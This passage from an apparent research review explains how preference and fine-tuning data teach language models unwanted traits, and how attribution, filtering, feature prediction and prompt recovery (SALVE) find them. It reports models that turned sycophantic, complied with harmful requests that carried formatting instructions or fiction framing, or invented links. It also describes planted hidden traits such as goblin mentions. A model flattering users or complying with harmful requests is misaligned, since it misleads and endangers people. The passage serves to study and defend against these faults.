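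Djuhera and colleagues adjusted the recipe after seeing the benchmark results, then reported the improvement on the same benchmarks, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller. None of the 14 benchmarks measures sycophancy or the refusal of harmful requests. A filter based on a reward model could worsen behaviour in these areas, because it tends to keep pairs that match the reward model's biases, such as the preference for confident wording described earlier. Razin and colleagues filtered by the similarity of the two responses, which addresses a different fault and might remove different pairs.

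### Tracing a behaviour to its pairs

When a model has learned something unwanted, researchers can use *data attribution* to look for the training examples responsible. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies this to a fault in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests after SFT, but after DPO it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

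The method compares two kinds of change in the model's *activations*, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. With h(y) for the SFT model's average activations over a response y to a given prompt:

behaviour vector = average of [h(DPO model's response) − h(SFT model's response)]

pair vector = h(chosen response) − h(rejected response)

The researchers computed the behaviour vector from 150 prompts that showed the fault. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely each pair vector pointed in the same direction. The top-ranked pairs mostly had a questionable request, a chosen response that complied and a rejected response that refused. Retraining on corrected data reduced the fault:

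| Correction | Fall in harmful responses | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | No loss on the benchmarks tested |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at school mathematics |
| Remove responses from 4 of the 20 source models | 84% | No loss at school mathematics |

Swapping a pair's labels has a greater effect than removing the pair, but is riskier. If the original label was correct, removing the pair only wastes it, while swapping trains the model to prefer the worse response.

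Ranking the whole dataset this way cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for an AI judge. *Concept Influence* (2026) supports using such cheap methods, as it proves that simple ones approximate a more expensive form of attribution.

### When no small set of pairs is responsible

Blank and colleagues tried to reduce the sycophancy that OLMo 3 acquired from its teacher models with Goodfire's method. They computed the behaviour vector from conversations in which the user objects to a correct answer, then ranked the preference pairs. Removing up to 60,000 pairs and retraining barely reduced sycophancy.

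Either the method had ranked the pairs badly or no small group of pairs was responsible for the sycophancy. A second experiment favours the latter explanation. Blank and colleagues trained models on random samples of the pairs that compare a larger model's response with a smaller one's. Sycophancy grew steadily with the size of the sample, much as the model's ability to rank the pairs did, and about 75,000 pairs were enough to make a model as sycophantic as the full DPO model. They infer that a developer could discard over 70% of the dataset without reducing sycophancy. Removing 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs leaves 200,000, far more than are needed to produce the same level of sycophancy.

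Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), found the same problem in SFT data. They fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and used several attribution methods to remove the examples that seemed to cause each of seven behaviours. Except for refusal, removing the top 10% of examples generally worked no better than removing 10% at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet the filtered model used such phrases as often as before. Deleting every bold marker from the training text did not reduce the share of answers that used bold.

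Rosser and Lee's methods had some success. When they mixed 6,000 examples of harmful financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, an AI judge picked out 97% of the harmful ones, and removing those it picked eliminated the misbehaviour that training on the mixture had caused. They suspect that most of the seven behaviours already existed in the model before SFT, as part of a typical assistant's manner, and that almost any assistant data brings them out. Training on coding problems alone did produce many of them. Their experiment used a small sample and restricted which changes training could make to the model, so a full SFT run might give different results.

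If a trait comes from the difference between two teachers, it makes more sense to change the teachers than to search for bad pairs. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, or letting a judge select responses from a large pool of models. Goodfire also got its best result by removing whole sources of responses, though it was correcting a fault visible in individual pairs.

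### Predicting the lesson before training

Attribution starts from a model that already behaves badly, but two methods from 2026 are meant to predict what a model will learn from a dataset before training.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) passes the pairs through a model whose internal features researchers have already interpreted, and measures which features appear more in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. Goodfire reports that these measurements predict most of what DPO will amplify or suppress (R² = 0.9). The method was applied mostly to OLMo 3's preference data, where it found groups of pairs that few people would have thought to test for. In one group, the prompt presents an unsafe request as fiction and the chosen response complies. Another group led the trained model to offer more web links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented.

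To test the method, Goodfire planted mentions of goblins in some of the responses. A model trained on this data brought up goblins in about half of its answers on unrelated subjects, and the method found the cause and removed the effect. It worked less well on real faults, where the corrections only partly reduced the invented links. Goodfire is building the method into a product, so tests by outside researchers would be valuable.

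Hu and colleagues instead try to express the hidden lesson as a readable system prompt. If a system prompt and a dataset push a model in the same direction, adding the prompt should make an untrained model fit the data better. Their method, SALVE, searches for such a prompt in three steps:

1. It puts 256 adjustable vectors in the place of a system prompt and tunes them to lower the DPO loss, without changing the model itself.
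2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into words.
3. It builds the text sentence by sentence. In each round, it samples 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts and keeps the four with the lowest loss.

The researchers first tested the method on number sequences generated by a model told to love a particular animal. The recovered prompt named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven common prompt-search methods never named it in 20 runs each, though an earlier method that also turns tuned vectors into words succeeded in 17 runs.

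For preference data, they used the pairs described earlier, selected for sycophancy or an evil persona, and ran the same search on randomly selected pairs as a control. An AI auditor read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training on the data would change a model. A separate judge checked whether any guess matched the hidden trait. Prompts from the random pairs were almost always generic and scored close to zero, unlike the best prompts from the selected pairs. This makes it unlikely that the method would produce sinister traits from any data.

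Recovered prompts need careful interpretation. Some contained invented details, such as a digression about carbohydrates in a prompt about sycophancy. In the experiments with numbers, SALVE also recovered traits that ordinary training on the same data did not pass on, so finding a trait does not prove that a model will learn it. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to carry a hidden trait. They name unplanned cases, such as OLMo 3's sycophancy, as a next step. In those cases, a single prompt might capture only the most obvious of many lessons.

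### Which check finds which fault

| Check | Faults it can find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading pairs | A choice that is wrong on its face | The chosen response complies with a dangerous request |
| Statistics over the dataset | A pattern across choices that each look defensible | Responses that stress sustainability usually lose |
| Training and testing a model | An effect that depends on the model, or appears in situations absent from the data | OLMo 3 gives up correct answers when users object |

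Reading individual pairs works best after a statistical method has shown where to look. Opening pairs at random would be a slow way to find 1,000 mislabelled refusals in Arena, but a person can confirm the mislabelling by reading a few dozen of the pairs the method ranks highest. Reading is also the only way to tell a harmful preference from a harmless one with a similar description.

Dataset statistics can miss a lesson that does not correspond to any feature they measure. An AI judge found that OLMo 3's chosen responses agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones, which would have reassured anyone checking for sycophancy. Likelihood displacement cannot be found by reading the text either, because it depends on how a particular model represents the two responses. Goodfire's predictions and SALVE may eventually detect some of these effects without a full training run, but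 so far they cannot replace one.

Training a model and then testing it can also miss problems, because a test covers only the situations its designers chose. Goodfire used much of the same preference data as Blank and colleagues, but with different models. It found almost no overall change in its sycophancy tests, but the trained model had begun to flatter users who sent it pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics.
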